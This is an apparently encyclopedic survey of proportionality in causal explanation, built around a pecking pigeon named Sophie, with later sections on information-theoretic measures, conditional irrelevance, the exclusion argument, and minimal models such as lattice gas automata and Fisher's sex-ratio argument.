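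Whether scarlet/cyan is a good variable depends on which colours the chip could be in the situation. If the chip comes from a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan chips, the variable is perfectly good. Otherwise the chip could be beige, and the variable fails because it has no value for beige. Exclusivity rules out the longer list, because a pigeon can see red and be tickled at the same time, so colour and tickling belong in separate variables.

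This removes scarlet/cyan without bringing in food and tickling, which is what Woodward needed. However, a variable with the values "red, or food, or tickling" and "none of these" always has exactly one of its values, so it meets both requirements as stated. McDonald's assumption that each variable represents one type of property of one thing does exclude it, but a critic can ask why colour is one type and "colour or tickling" is not. The factory is also a problem, because a chip made there must be either red or not red, so both variables pass and (P) gives no reason to choose between them.

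### Naturalness

A more direct solution is to say that only some properties mark real divisions in the world. David Lewis called these properties *natural*. Being red and being tickled would each be more natural than being red or tickled. Yablo suggested in 2003 that we trade naturalness off against proportionality, so that we prefer a more general cause only if it isn't too unnatural. Jens Jäger has proposed a similar trade-off, using a measure of how badly disjunctive a cause is.

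Franklin-Hall doubts that appealing to natural properties explains much. If we identify natural properties by which ones scientists cite, we have only restated the scientists' preferences. Blanchard adds that the appeal would fit poorly with interventionism, which many people like because it assumes so little about metaphysics. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* treats this as less of a problem, since theories of causation already rely on laws and counterfactuals, which are no less mysterious.

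A more serious objection is that naturalness can give the wrong answer. Imagine a pigeon that pecks at red or yellow targets, and suppose physicists discover that all and only red or yellow objects reflect a special kind of photon. "Red or yellow" would then be fairly natural. But if the pigeon's eye responds to the frequency of the light and not to the kind of photon, the discovery is irrelevant to why she pecks, so it should not make "red or yellow" a better explanation.

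Franklin-Hall also considers a practical restriction from John Campbell, who prefers variables that we can actually manipulate. We can change what someone does much more easily by talking to her than by adjusting her neurons, which might be why we explain her behaviour psychologically. But then the right level of explanation would change whenever someone invented a new instrument, and it is hard to see how the restriction would apply to astrophysics, where we can manipulate almost nothing.

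### Cohesion

Strevens and Rubenstein use similarity to restrict generality. Strevens's *cohesion* requirement limits how dissimilar the processes covered by one description can be.

Rubenstein (2023), in *Cohesive proportionality*, applies the requirement to causes themselves. On this view, a cause must be cohesive and sufficient for its effect, and anything broader must lack one of these properties. The motivating example is a pigeon trained to peck at red tiles and green tiles. "Red or green" is more general than "red" and still sufficient, but surely a tile's redness can be a cause of her pecking.

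This example is difficult for Woodward and Blanchard. A tile can't be red and green all over, so the two colours are alternatives and neither philosopher has a reason to separate them. Blanchard's exhaustivity even favours "red or green". The result is easier to accept if proportionality measures only the quality of an explanation, because "red" is then still a cause, and "red or green" does convey something about this bird that "red" leaves out. The result is much worse for anyone who makes proportionality a condition on truth.

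We can't tell whether a cause is cohesive by looking for the word "or". Rubenstein points out that we could invent a word, "gred", for anything red or green, while "red or orange" seems cohesive even though it contains an "or". Cohesion has to depend on how similar the possibilities are. We can think of colours as forming a space in which red is a region, orange lies between red and yellow, and scarlet is closer to crimson than to cyan.

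*Proportionality in Causation, Part II* mentions several ways to make this precise. One is to require that any two points in the region be connected by a path that stays inside it. Another is to require that this path be straight. Both exclude "red or green", since other colours lie between the two, but only the second excludes "red or tickled". Imagine a map with colour along one axis and the strength of tickling along the other. The red strip and the tickled strip cross where the pigeon sees red and is tickled, so a path through the crossing connects any point in one strip to any point in the other. But a straight line from "red and not tickled" to "green and tickled just enough" passes outside both strips.

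Strevens takes the relevant similarities from fundamental physics. Brian Weatherson objected that good explanations in psychology or economics often cover processes that are physically very different, and that what seems to matter is similarity by the standards of those fields. Rubenstein agrees, and suggests that the similarities may come partly from high-level laws. This gives better results, but it brings back a version of Franklin-Hall's complaint about naturalness, because we again depend on the sciences to determine which groupings are good. Carolina Sartorio has also argued that some causes really are disjunctive. If she is right, we should weigh cohesion against generality instead of always requiring cohesion.

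Even so, cohesion may be hard to avoid. Rubenstein argues that the replies based on naturalness and on interventions both fail without cohesion. This is plausible at least for Woodward's reply, because deciding whether two shades of red affect a pigeon by one pathway or two looks a lot like deciding whether the processes are similar enough.

### Hemlock, black holes and blindfolds

Three further cases test the definitions. In the first, a more general description could displace a good cause. In the other two, someone adds a condition to a cause that seemed fine without it.

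| Rival description | Yablo | Strevens | List and Menzies | Woodward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "some poison" instead of "hemlock" | hemlock was not required | hemlock is too specific, unless poisons kill by dissimilar processes | hemlock fails if other poisons are relevant | hemlock is a cause but explains less |
| "red, and black holes exist" instead of "red" | excluded only if it is a determinate of red | excluded, since we can delete the black holes | passes if red does | does as well as red |
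| "red, and no blindfold" instead of "red" | red is not enough, if the rival is a determinate of red | no problem if the missing blindfold is a background condition | red fails if blindfolded pigeons are relevant | the equation for red is less accurate |

The hemlock case is difficult because "some poison" doesn't look like an artificial list and is not obviously less natural than "hemlock". Yet "Socrates died because he drank hemlock" is, if anything, the better explanation. Blanchard's principle gives the right result. A person can drink two poisons, so the poisons are distinct, and removing one that Socrates never drank would not have saved him. Vaassen's weaker condition keeps hemlock as a cause, but it does not explain why "some poison" is no improvement.

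McDonald, who holds that causes must be proportional, defends the hemlock claim against a similar rival. Socrates would also have died if he had eaten hemlock leaves, so it may seem that the real cause was his consuming hemlock. She replies that when we hear the story, we assume he had no other way to take the poison, because a cooperative speaker would have mentioned one. The relevant alternative is that he didn't drink it, and then he would have lived. If his jailer could afford only leaves or a drink, and was going to give him one of them, she thinks we would cite his consuming hemlock. Neil McDonnell and Brad Weslake deny that such claims depend on context in this way. They argue that people agree about these examples although the stories leave a great deal open, which suggests that the missing details don't matter. McDonald can reply that people agree because they fill in the details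 in the same way, and we can't decide who is right from the examples alone.

In the black-hole case, Woodward could say that if we removed the black holes and kept the red target, Sophie would still peck. But this reply helps only if such a remote possibility is relevant, and in the example we assume that it is not.

Verónica Gómez Sánchez gives a related example that is also a problem for Yablo. A coin makes a certain sound when it hits the floor, because of its size and shape. Coins of different values usually differ in size and shape, so a coin of a different value would probably have sounded different. Yablo's test doesn't exclude the value as a cause, because size and shape are not a more specific form of value. Interventionists can exclude it, because the coin would sound the same if the government declared it worthless and changed nothing else.

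The blindfold case raises the question of what should count as part of the cause. Jäger suggests that proportionality applies to the whole cause, including the conditions it needs, and that context then determines which part we mention. This works if we can separate the conditions from the cause, as we can with a blindfold, but Vaassen describes a case in which we can't. A red target could eject a particle with enough momentum to kill the pigeon, which is physically possible though absurdly unlikely. A red target is therefore not quite enough to make her peck, but a red target that behaves normally is. Behaving normally concerns how the target itself is presented, so it isn't a separate fact about the pigeon or the room. Yablo's definition favours the longer description, and so does Vaassen's, because it still requires a cause to be enough for its effect. They can avoid this by ignoring such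 remote possibilities, but then they need a rule for deciding which ones to ignore.

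## Can a high-level explanation beat a complete low-level one?

Another alternative to "because it was red" is a complete physical description, particle by particle, of Sophie, the target and the light between them. Many philosophers think the short answer would still be better, and not just because it is more convenient. Brad Weslake and Franklin-Hall have both argued that interventionism does not support this view.

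Their argument starts from the interventionist idea that an explanation is better the more what-if questions it answers. Any change in the target's colour is also a change in its particles, so a complete physical account already covers what would have happened if the target had been green. It also covers what would have happened if a particular nerve cell in Sophie's eye had failed to fire, which we can't learn from "because it was red". According to Weslake, the physical account covers the consequences of every physically possible change. By the interventionists' own standard, it should therefore always be the better explanation, and the only reason to use high-level explanations would be that we can't do the calculations.

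Weslake thinks high-level explanations can be better because they apply to more possible worlds. The ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, would hold in a world whose particles obeyed Newton's laws as well as in ours, where they obey quantum mechanics. Woodward finds this unconvincing. He imagines a world in which little men push the molecules around exactly as the gas law requires, and asks why that possibility should make the law a better explanation of real gases. In his view, the law holds because our quantum physics has certain general features, and the Newtonian world is relevant only because it shares them.

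### Explanations that someone can produce

Woodward's reply relies on (P*) being restricted to explanations that someone can actually produce. In the mid-1950s the physicist Richard Feynman remarked that he did not understand superconductivity, the complete loss of electrical resistance in some very cold materials. He had helped to create quantum electrodynamics, the theory that governs the electrons involved, and he presumably knew that superconductivity must follow from it in principle. If knowing this were enough to explain superconductivity, he would already have had an explanation. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer later won a Nobel Prize for showing what superconductivity depends on. Similarly, economists would still study the stock market after being told that share prices follow from particle physics.

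Woodward accepts that our limits affect which explanations we can produce, but he resists the conclusion that we prefer high-level explanations only because of those limits. He compares the case to mathematical proof, where there is an objective difference between knowing that a proof exists and writing it down, even if what we can write down depends on our abilities. He also doubts that anyone can judge whether a particle-level explanation of share prices would be better or worse than an economist's, since we have no idea what it would be like.

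That reply seems right as advice about how to do science. But Weslake and Franklin-Hall deliberately set our limits aside, so it changes their question more than it answers it. Anyone who thinks "red" would be the better explanation even for a being with unlimited ability to calculate needs a different argument.

### Conditional irrelevance

Our limits also can't explain why high-level explanations are available at all. A system's behaviour might depend on thousands of small details that no short list of variables can summarize, and then there would be no simple explanation of it, however much we wanted one. The physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff called this possibility "model chaos". If it were common, an engineer would have to model a bulldozer's quarks before modelling the bulldozer.

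Woodward's account of why we can usually ignore the quarks relies on *conditional irrelevance*. Let E be what we want to explain, X a small set of high-level variables and Y a much larger set of low-level ones. Y is irrelevant to E conditional on X if:

1. for each variable in X, some intervention on it would change E;
2. interventions on Y would also change E;
3. once X has particular values, no intervention on Y that is consistent with those values would change E.

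The second condition excludes details that never mattered, such as the colour of Putnam's peg. For Sophie, X is whether the target is red and Y is its exact shade. Changing the shade can stop her from pecking, but not if the target stays red.

Now take a gas in a sealed, rigid container. Let E be its pressure, X its temperature, and Y the positions and momenta of its molecules, which are six numbers per molecule. Heating the gas raises the pressure, and so does speeding up all the molecules, so the first two conditions hold. But if we rearrange the molecules and make some faster and others slower while keeping the temperature the same, the pressure does not change. The temperature already contains everything about the molecules that matters for the pressure.

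This is not quite true of every arrangement. If all the molecules flew straight back and forth between the same two walls, there would be no pressure on the other walls. Woodward says that the exceptions form a set of measure zero, which means roughly that an arrangement picked at random has no chance of being one of them. He therefore allows weaker versions of the third condition that require Y to be irrelevant only for almost all its values, or for the values likely to occur.

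Conditional irrelevance requires more than *multiple realizability*, the fact that different low-level states can underlie the same high-level one. Many arrangements of molecules have the same temperature, but the third condition requires them to have the same effect on E as well. Whether low-level details are conditionally irrelevant therefore depends on what we are explaining. Temperature makes the molecular details irrelevant to the pressure, but we need quantum mechanics to explain how much heat it takes to warm a particular gas by one degree. Woodward thinks that facts about the brain often matter to behaviour even when we know all the psychological facts, and that an explanation combining the two is then better than a purely psychological one.

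Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn’t physics matter more?*, builds on this account. Philosophers often call a high-level science *autonomous* if it can proceed without the details of a lower-level one. Robertson treats autonomy as a matter of degree, though philosophers tend to treat it as all or nothing, because a high-level fact can make some low-level details irrelevant and leave others relevant. She also extends the idea beyond causes to laws and to descriptions of how a system changes over time. On her view, physics matters to biology, since every organism is made of particles, but a biologist can ignore most of it because it makes no further difference once the biological facts are in place.

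Where conditional irrelevance holds, the high-level explanation is no worse than the low-level one, even for someone who has both. Woodward does not claim that it is better.

### The exclusion argument

Some philosophers of mind want a stronger result. They hope to show that a mental state can be the cause of an action and that the underlying brain state is not. They are responding to the *exclusion argument*, which Jaegwon Kim developed. It concerns properties that *supervene* on physical ones, meaning that they cannot differ unless something physical does too. In outline it runs as follows:

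1. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause.
2. Mental properties supervene on physical properties but are distinct from them.
3. If a property is causally sufficient for an effect, no distinct property that supervenes on it causes that effect.
4. Therefore mental properties have no physical effects.

The argument about pain and the wince was one instance of this. McDonnell (2016), in *Causal exclusion and the limits of proportionality*, points out that the same reasoning could also rule out blood type, air pressure and acidity as causes.

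List and Menzies use proportionality to reject the third premise. A target's being red supervenes on its being scarlet, and its being scarlet is sufficient for Sophie to peck, so the third premise implies that its being red cannot cause the pecking. But on their definition, red is the cause and scarlet is not. The reverse holds for Alice, a pigeon who pecks only at scarlet. Whether the high-level or the low-level property is the cause therefore depends on the case. List and Menzies expect that the mental property usually is, because the way a brain realizes an intention usually makes no difference to the action.

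Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, doubt that a high-level explanation often beats a complete low-level one. Suppose a mental state leads to a second mental state with probability 0.70 when one brain state realizes it, and 0.69 when another does. Which brain state realizes it then makes a tiny difference to the probability. Given how complicated brains are, they expect such differences to be very common.

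McDonnell objects to the definition itself, because it makes many ordinary causal claims false. If a dog's bark wakes a baby but a slamming door would also have woken her, the bark, like Socrates' hemlock, is too specific to count as the cause. It is hard to see what could justify accepting such a definition, since philosophers usually test theories of causation against ordinary claims.

When Suzy breaks the window while Billy is ready to throw, the definition also wrongly implies that her throw is not a cause. McDonnell considers two repairs. One is to divide the process from her throw to the breaking into steps. Her throw is proportional to the rock passing a certain point in the air, since Billy's rock would have taken another path. The rock passing that point is arguably proportional to the window breaking, because by then Billy has given up. But the throw is still not proportional to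 the breaking, so the first event in a chain of proportional causes need not be proportional to the last. The other repair is to hold fixed the fact that Billy did not throw. Then the window would have survived without Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause. By the same rule, however, we should hold fixed that the target was not crimson when we ask what would have happened if it had not been scarlet. Sophie would then not have pecked, so scarlet would count as a cause and the argument against the exclusion premise would fail.

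McDonnell concludes, as Woodward and Weslake do, that proportionality measures only explanatory value. If so, it does not help answer the exclusion argument, which is about causation. He adds that all causal facts may reduce to facts of physics even though our explanations do not, and that this view may be enough for people who mainly want to defend psychology and biology as sciences.

Interventionists have another way to reject the third premise. By Woodward's minimal condition, red and scarlet both cause the pecking, so neither excludes the other. This reply is harder to apply to pain, because an intervention on pain is supposed to affect other variables only through the pain, and nobody can change a person's pain without changing her brain. Woodward has proposed a separate definition of intervention for such cases, but philosophers still disagree about how it should work. Someone who accepts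 the exclusion argument can also reply that the minimal condition is too weak, and that a real cause has to do more than make a difference.

### Measuring proportionality

If proportionality comes in degrees, it should be possible to measure it. Most proposals use *entropy*, which measures how uncertain we are about the value of a variable:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The result is in bits. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, and a choice among eight equally likely colours has 3. Paul Griffiths and colleagues suggested in 2015 that we measure a cause by how much our uncertainty about the effect falls when we learn which value of the cause an intervention has produced. As Gebharter and Eronen state the definition, the information that X gives about Y is

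I(Y; X̂) = H(Y) − H(Y | X̂)

where the hat means that someone has set X by intervention, and H(Y | X̂) is the average uncertainty that remains about Y. The hat matters because yellow fingers are a sign of lung cancer, but painting someone's fingers yellow tells us nothing about whether she will get it.

This quantity does not penalize irrelevant detail. Arnaud Pocheville, Griffiths and Karola Stotz proposed a way to measure proportionality in 2017, but later accounts of it differ. According to Gebharter and Eronen, they looked for causes that maximize I(Y; X̂) while keeping H(X | Y) small, so that each value of the effect goes with few values of the cause. *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* describes only the first condition, and on that reading a cause is not penalized for being too specific.

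Gebharter and Eronen themselves divide the shared information by the joint entropy of cause and effect, H(Y, X̂), which is the uncertainty about the two taken together:

proportionality = I(Y; X̂) / H(Y, X̂)

It equals 1 when each value of the cause goes with exactly one value of the effect and vice versa. They distinguish this from the *specificity* of the cause, which measures how much control over the effect the cause gives us:

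specificity = I(Y; X̂) / H(Y)

Suppose the trainer picks one of eight colours at random, and two of them, scarlet and crimson, are red. Sophie pecks only at the reds, which is a quarter of the time, so the entropy of her pecking is 0.81 bits. Let "warm" cover four of the colours, including both reds.

| Cause variable | Entropy (bits) | Information about pecking (bits) | Proportionality | Specificity |
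|---|---|---|---|---|
| all eight colours | 3.00 | 0.81 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| red / not red | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| scarlet / not scarlet | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| warm / not warm | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.38 |

The red/not-red variable scores highest for proportionality, as it should. The eight-colour variable gives just as much information about whether she pecks, but most of its entropy is irrelevant to that.

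The numbers depend on how often the trainer uses each colour. If she shows red and not-red targets equally often, and picks evenly among the colours within each group, the entropy of pecking rises to 1 bit and the information from red/not-red rises with it. The proportionality of the eight-colour variable goes from 0.27 to 0.36, although nothing about Sophie has changed. Gebharter and Eronen use the actual frequencies of the cause's values. This is reasonable, but it means the measure partly reflects the trainer's choice of targets.

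The measure also does not help with Franklin-Hall's scarlet/cyan variable. If these are the only possible colours, knowing the colour tells us whether Sophie pecks and vice versa, so the variable gets a perfect score.

### Why specificity favours the lower level

Gebharter and Eronen use these measures to compare a high-level cause with the low-level states that realize it. They find that either can be more proportional to the effect, so we can't settle in advance which will be. But the high-level variable can never be more specific than the low-level one, because the low-level state fixes the high-level one and so carries at least as much information about the effect.

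In one of their examples, a high-level variable has two states, each with two realizers. The first state's realizers are equally likely, and they lead to a certain effect with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8. Both of the second state's realizers lead to the effect with probability 0.2. The high-level variable is more proportional to the effect (0.085 against 0.069) because it makes fewer distinctions, but the low-level variable is more specific (0.195 against 0.158) because it distinguishes between the first state's two realizers.

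They argue that if a good explanation is one that answers many what-if questions, then explanations should be judged by their specificity. By that standard, a high-level explanation is never better than a low-level one. The two are equally good when the extra low-level detail gives no further information about the effect, which is Woodward's conditional irrelevance. They also argue that Woodward's revised condition (P*) amounts to a demand for specificity, since he dropped the requirement that the cause have no superfluous values.

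The mathematics is correct, but the result is not very surprising. Simplifying a variable can preserve or lose the information it carries, but can't add any. Gebharter and Eronen make the challenge from Weslake and Franklin-Hall exact, and they rely on the same assumption, that an explanation gets better only by telling us more about what the effect depends on. Anyone who thinks irrelevant detail makes an explanation worse has to reject that assumption. Gebharter and Eronen acknowledge that other accounts of explanatory power may give different results.

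### Grouping causes by their effects

In another sense, high-level claims can be more informative than low-level ones. *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* (Fang and Zhang 2024) starts from *causal feature learning*, a machine-learning method developed by Krzysztof Chalupka, Pietro Perona and Frederick Eberhardt. The method is meant for problems such as finding which feature of a camera image, described pixel by pixel, makes a self-driving car stop. The answer might be a red traffic light, which isn't itself one of the pixels.

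The method starts with the most detailed description available and considers how likely each value of the effect would be if someone brought about each detailed state. It then puts two states x₁ and x₂ in the same group if and only if

p(Y = y | do(x₁)) = p(Y = y | do(x₂)) for every value y of the effect

where "do" means that someone has brought about the state by intervention. For Sophie, the detailed states could be all the hues on a colour wheel, from 0 to 360 degrees. Every red hue makes her peck with probability 1 and every other hue with probability 0, so we get two groups, red and not-red.

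Fang and Zhang say that a variable has *determinate* effects if it doesn't matter how someone brings about each of its values. Scarlet/not-scarlet doesn't have determinate effects, because we could make a target not scarlet by making it crimson or by making it cyan, and only the crimson target would make Sophie peck. They call a cause variable proportional if it has determinate effects and no coarser version of it does.

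This deals with the scarlet/cyan variable. Scarlet is a kind of red and cyan is a kind of not-red, so red/not-red is a coarser version of scarlet/cyan that also has determinate effects. The original method did not allow this comparison, because it covered only ways of dividing up the same set of colours.

They also prove that if a variable has determinate effects on pecking and makes a difference to it, so does every finer version of that variable. If red/not-red is such a cause, so are scarlet/cyan and crimson/amber. The converse is false, because if a pigeon pecks at scarlet but ignores crimson, scarlet/cyan could be such a cause but red/not-red could not.

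Fang and Zhang do not contradict Gebharter and Eronen, because they compare what follows from the bare claim that one variable is a cause of another, whereas Gebharter and Eronen measure how much a variable's value tells us about the effect. Fang and Zhang's argument also leaves open that a low-level explanation could be better, because someone who lists all eight colours and says which of them make Sophie peck has told us everything that the claim about red entails. They accept that a detailed explanation may contain useful information about mechanisms that their comparison does not cover.

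Their definition deals less well with the list of food, tickling and red targets. If we include tickling among the possibilities, they accept that "red or tickled" is more proportional than "red". They think that in the usual story we assume nobody is tickling the pigeon and consider only changes of colour. They reject Blanchard's suggestion that this case differs from that of scarlet and crimson because a pigeon can see red while someone tickles her. We can redescribe the combined cause as "red, or tickled without seeing red", whose two possibilities exclude each other just as scarlet and crimson do.

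### Do people prefer proportional causes?

Causal feature learning separates two states if their effects differ at all. *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* describes a case in which this seems unhelpful. Suppose that smoking 20 Marlboros a day for ten years is slightly more likely to cause lung cancer than smoking 20 cigarettes of another brand. A model that distinguishes the brands gives more information about cancer, but someone who only wants to avoid the disease might ignore the difference and just not smoke. Kinney and Lombrozo call discarding information in this way *lossy compression*. They suggest asking how much someone would pay to know which intervention had taken place before acting. If she would pay nothing extra to learn the brand as well as whether a person smokes, she loses nothing of value by leaving the brand out.

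Whether people actually reason this way is a separate question. In *Distinguishing Genuine from Spurious Causes*, Lien and Cheng (2000) argued that people can systematically tell real causes from things that merely accompany an effect, even when they have no innate knowledge of the particular causal connection and cannot control for other possible causes. Woodward cites their experiments in support of proportionality, but the experiments don't show whether people will give up information for a simpler cause. When Kinney and Lombrozo wrote their commentary, they knew of no study that had tested this directly for general causal claims.

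Kinney and Lombrozo's *Evaluations of Causal Claims Reflect a Trade-Off Between Informativeness and Compression* describes two experiments in which participants evaluated simpler and more detailed claims about the same causal system. Their evaluations depended on how much information the simpler claim lost. This was true whether the simpler claim used a coarser variable, such as "smoking" instead of smoking a particular brand, or left out a background condition, such as that red targets make Sophie peck only when there is light. Leaving out a background condition concerns stability, so people may judge proportionality and stability in the same way.

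In three further studies, with 1,391 participants in total, Kinney and Lombrozo asked people to choose between causal models. In *Lossy Compression and the Granularity of Causal Representation* (2023), they report that participants preferred the more compressed model when everything else was equal, and also accepted some loss of information. In *Building compressed causal models of the world* (2024), they propose that the best trade-off between compression and information depends on how much the information is worth to a particular person in a particular situation.

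Participants' preference for compression when nothing is lost fits poorly with (P*), which is neutral between models of this kind, such as "red" and the full list of colours with a rule for pecking. The parsimony requirement that Woodward dropped may therefore be closer to how people judge. The studies do not show that the simpler model is a better explanation, since people might prefer it because it is easier to remember or use.

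In his reply to Kinney and Lombrozo, Woodward accepts that people often make such trade-offs, but thinks the gas case is different, because temperature leaves out almost nothing that matters for the pressure. He also separates two reasons for accepting a loss. A coarser claim may apply to a wider range of situations, which is an advantage for almost anyone trying to understand causes, or it may just save time and memory. He doubts there is one correct way to weigh these against proportionality. Someone deciding whether to start smoking has little use for the differences between brands, but a regulator deciding which brands to restrict needs to know them.

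## What is a minimal model explanation?

"Red" leaves out the target's exact shade, but it is still a true description of it. Scientists often simplify much more drastically. They explain how gases behave using molecules that never collide, and how water flows using particles that can move in only six directions. Proportionality is a standard for comparing true descriptions of a cause, so we can't use it to judge whether models like these explain anything.

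The physicist Nigel Goldenfeld wrote in 1992 that a minimal model is the one that "most economically caricatures the essential physics". Philosophers use the term in two ways and disagree about how such a simplified model can explain real phenomena.

### Two uses of the term

In *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), Michael Weisberg describes a minimal model as one that includes only the core causal factors behind a phenomenon. Strevens's procedure for deleting irrelevant statements has a similar result, and he holds that a model's falsehoods show which factors make no difference. For example, textbooks often derive Boyle's law, that halving a gas's volume at a fixed temperature doubles its pressure, from a model in which the molecules never collide with one another. Real molecules collide constantly, but Strevens argues that the collisions make no difference to the law.

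Other idealizations are temporary. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* describes Ernan McMullin's account of "Galilean" idealization, in which scientists distort a system to make the calculations manageable and can in principle correct the distortion as their science improves. If Strevens is right about Boyle's law, scientists don't need to add the collisions back into the explanation.

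On this use of the term, a minimal model explains because it is accurate about the things that matter. Robert Batterman and Collin Rice call this a *common-features account*, the view that a model explains through the relevant features it shares with its target. In a 2014 paper, they argued that a model can also explain when it shares almost nothing with real systems, as long as someone can demonstrate that the differences are irrelevant.

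Batterman and Rice also have a particular kind of explanandum in mind, namely patterns that occur in physically diverse systems, as *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* emphasizes. Someone who asks why a strut buckled may want to know what happened to that strut, or why struts in general buckle at a certain load. Batterman and Rice's explanations answer the general kind of question, such as why water, air and oil all flow in similar ways.

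### A fluid made of hopping particles

Their first case is the *lattice gas automaton*, which Uriel Frisch, Brosl Hasslacher and Yves Pomeau introduced in 1986. It consists of identical particles on a flat grid of triangles, so that each site has six neighbours arranged in a hexagon. Rothman and Zaleski, in *Lattice-gas models of phase separation*, give the rules in detail. In the simplest version they are:

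1. Each particle points in one of the six directions, and no two particles at the same site may point the same way.
2. At each tick of the clock, every particle hops to the next site in its direction.
3. Particles that land on the same site may then collide. Two that meet head-on both turn by 60 degrees, clockwise or anticlockwise with equal probability. Three whose directions are 120 degrees apart also turn by 60 degrees.
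4. All other particles keep their directions.

Collisions change neither the number of particles nor their total momentum. For example, when two particles meet head-on, their momenta cancel, and the momenta still cancel after both particles turn. In *Simple Lessons from Complexity*, Goldenfeld and Kadanoff (1999) describe a version of the model as a square dance. When the caller shouts "promenade", each dancer takes a step forward. When the caller shouts "swing your partner", all the arrows at a site rotate by 60 degrees if they cancel out.

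The individual particles look nothing like a fluid. But if we average the velocities of many particles in each region of the grid, we get a smooth flow. At low speeds it obeys, to a good approximation, the Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers use for real fluids:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −(1/ρ)∇p + ν∇²u

∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity of the flow, p the pressure, ρ the density and ν the viscosity, which measures how strongly neighbouring layers of fluid drag on each other. Kadanoff points out in *On two levels* that the first equation essentially expresses conservation of momentum, and the second conservation of mass. Since the hopping particles conserve both, he expected them to obey the equations under the right conditions.

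Simulations support this. When the particles stream past a flat plate, vortices form behind it, as they do in real fluids. In a channel, a slow-moving fluid flows fastest in the middle, and a graph of its speed from wall to wall is a parabola. According to Los Alamos Science's *Discrete Fluids* (1987), Kadanoff and two colleagues found the same parabola in the lattice gas, to within the precision of their simulation.

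The lattice gas matches a real fluid only within limits. In the lattice gas, the term (u·∇)u has an extra factor of (3 − ρ)/(6 − ρ), where ρ is the average number of particles per site. This factor is 0.4 when there is one particle per site, whereas in a real fluid it is 1. If the density is nearly uniform, the factor is nearly constant and physicists can absorb it by changing the units of velocity. At high speeds, the model stops behaving like an ordinary fluid.

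### Locality, conservation and symmetry

Following Goldenfeld and Kadanoff, Batterman and Rice single out three features that the lattice gas shares with real fluids:

- *Locality*: particles affect only other particles in their immediate neighbourhood.
- *Conservation*: the number of particles and their total momentum stay the same.
- *Symmetry*: the fluid behaves the same way in every direction.

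An earlier model shows that symmetry matters. In the 1970s Jean Hardy, Olivier de Pazzis and Pomeau studied particles on a square grid, with four directions instead of six. Their rules were local and conserved both particles and momentum, but the resulting flow depended on its direction relative to the grid. This fault is not obvious at first, because in NetLogo's *Lattice Gas Automaton*, a version of the square model, a disc of particles in the middle of the grid sends out a wave that looks circular.

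Rothman and Zaleski trace the problem to the momentum that a flow carries, which depends on the symmetries of the grid. Each direction in which a particle can move makes an angle with the flow. The sum of the squares of the cosines of these angles matters for pressure and sound waves, and the sum of their fourth powers matters for the momentum that the flow carries.

| Grid | Flow relative to the grid | Sum of cos² | Sum of cos⁴ |
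|---|---|---|---|
| square | along a grid line | 2 | 2 |
| square | halfway between two grid lines | 2 | 1 |
| hexagonal | along a grid line | 3 | 2.25 |
| hexagonal | halfway between two grid lines | 3 | 2.25 |

On the square grid, the squares add up to the same number in both directions, so the wave looks circular, but the fourth powers add up to different numbers. On the hexagonal grid, both sums are the same in every direction.

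In three dimensions, no regular grid has enough symmetry for particles that all move at the same speed. *Discrete Fluids* describes a solution in which the particles move on a four-dimensional grid that is only one site thick in the fourth dimension. Each site has 24 neighbours. This grid is even less like water than the flat grid, but it has the right symmetry, and the simulated flows agree well with standard calculations.

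A model can also conserve too much. When researchers at Los Alamos removed the three-particle collisions, no vortices formed behind the plate. If particles collide only in head-on pairs, the difference between the numbers moving in opposite directions along each of the grid's three axes never changes. That makes three conserved quantities, but momentum in a plane has only two independent components. The extra conserved quantity has no counterpart in a real fluid, and three-particle collisions get rid of it.

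Most other details of the collisions do not affect the form of the equations, though Rothman and Zaleski note that they do affect numbers such as the viscosity. Adding collisions among four particles, for instance, makes the gas less viscous. The details are therefore irrelevant to why so many fluids obey the Navier–Stokes equations, but not to why honey flows more slowly than water.

### Why there are about as many males as females

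Batterman and Rice's second case comes from biology. In many species roughly equal numbers of males and females are born, although a few males could father all the young. R. A. Fisher gave an explanation in 1930. Every child has one father and one mother, so the males of a generation have as many children in total as the females do. If males are scarce, the average male has more children than the average female, so parents who produce extra sons have more grandchildren. If the tendency to produce sons is heritable, it spreads until males are no longer scarce.

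Sons and daughters may not cost their parents the same amount of food or effort. Suppose a generation consists of *m* sons who cost *a* units each and *f* daughters who cost *b* units each, and that they go on to have G children in total. Each son has G/*m* children on average and each daughter has G/*f*. Selection stops favouring either sex when a unit spent on sons yields as many grandchildren as a unit spent on daughters:

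G/(*ma*) = G/(*fb*), and therefore *ma* = *fb*

Parents as a group then spend the same total resources on each sex. If sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, there are equal numbers of them. If a son takes twice as much as a daughter, there are twice as many daughters. The table shows this for parents who have 300 units of resources and 600 grandchildren in total, where a son takes 2 units and a daughter takes 1.

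| Sons | Daughters | Children per son | Children per daughter | Grandchildren per unit spent on sons | Grandchildren per unit spent on daughters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 75 | 150 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 50 | 200 | 12 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

Parents do better by having more daughters when there are equal numbers of sons and daughters, and by having more sons when there are four daughters for every son. The middle row is the only one in which they gain nothing by changing the ratio.

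The number of grandchildren cancels out of the equation, so it makes no difference whether a species lays thousands of eggs or raises one calf at a time. The equation also has no term for how an animal's sex is determined or what it eats. Batterman and Rice point to a single feature that the species share, a constant rate at which parents can exchange sons for daughters. Here, parents who raise one fewer son can always raise two more daughters.

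Some details Fisher left out do matter. He assumed in effect that sons compete for mates with all the males in the population. In some parasitic wasps, brothers compete mainly with one another to mate with their sisters, so a mother gains little from having many sons. W. D. Hamilton showed in 1967 that this is why such species produce far more females than males. Like the square grid, these wasps are a case where the result doesn't apply.

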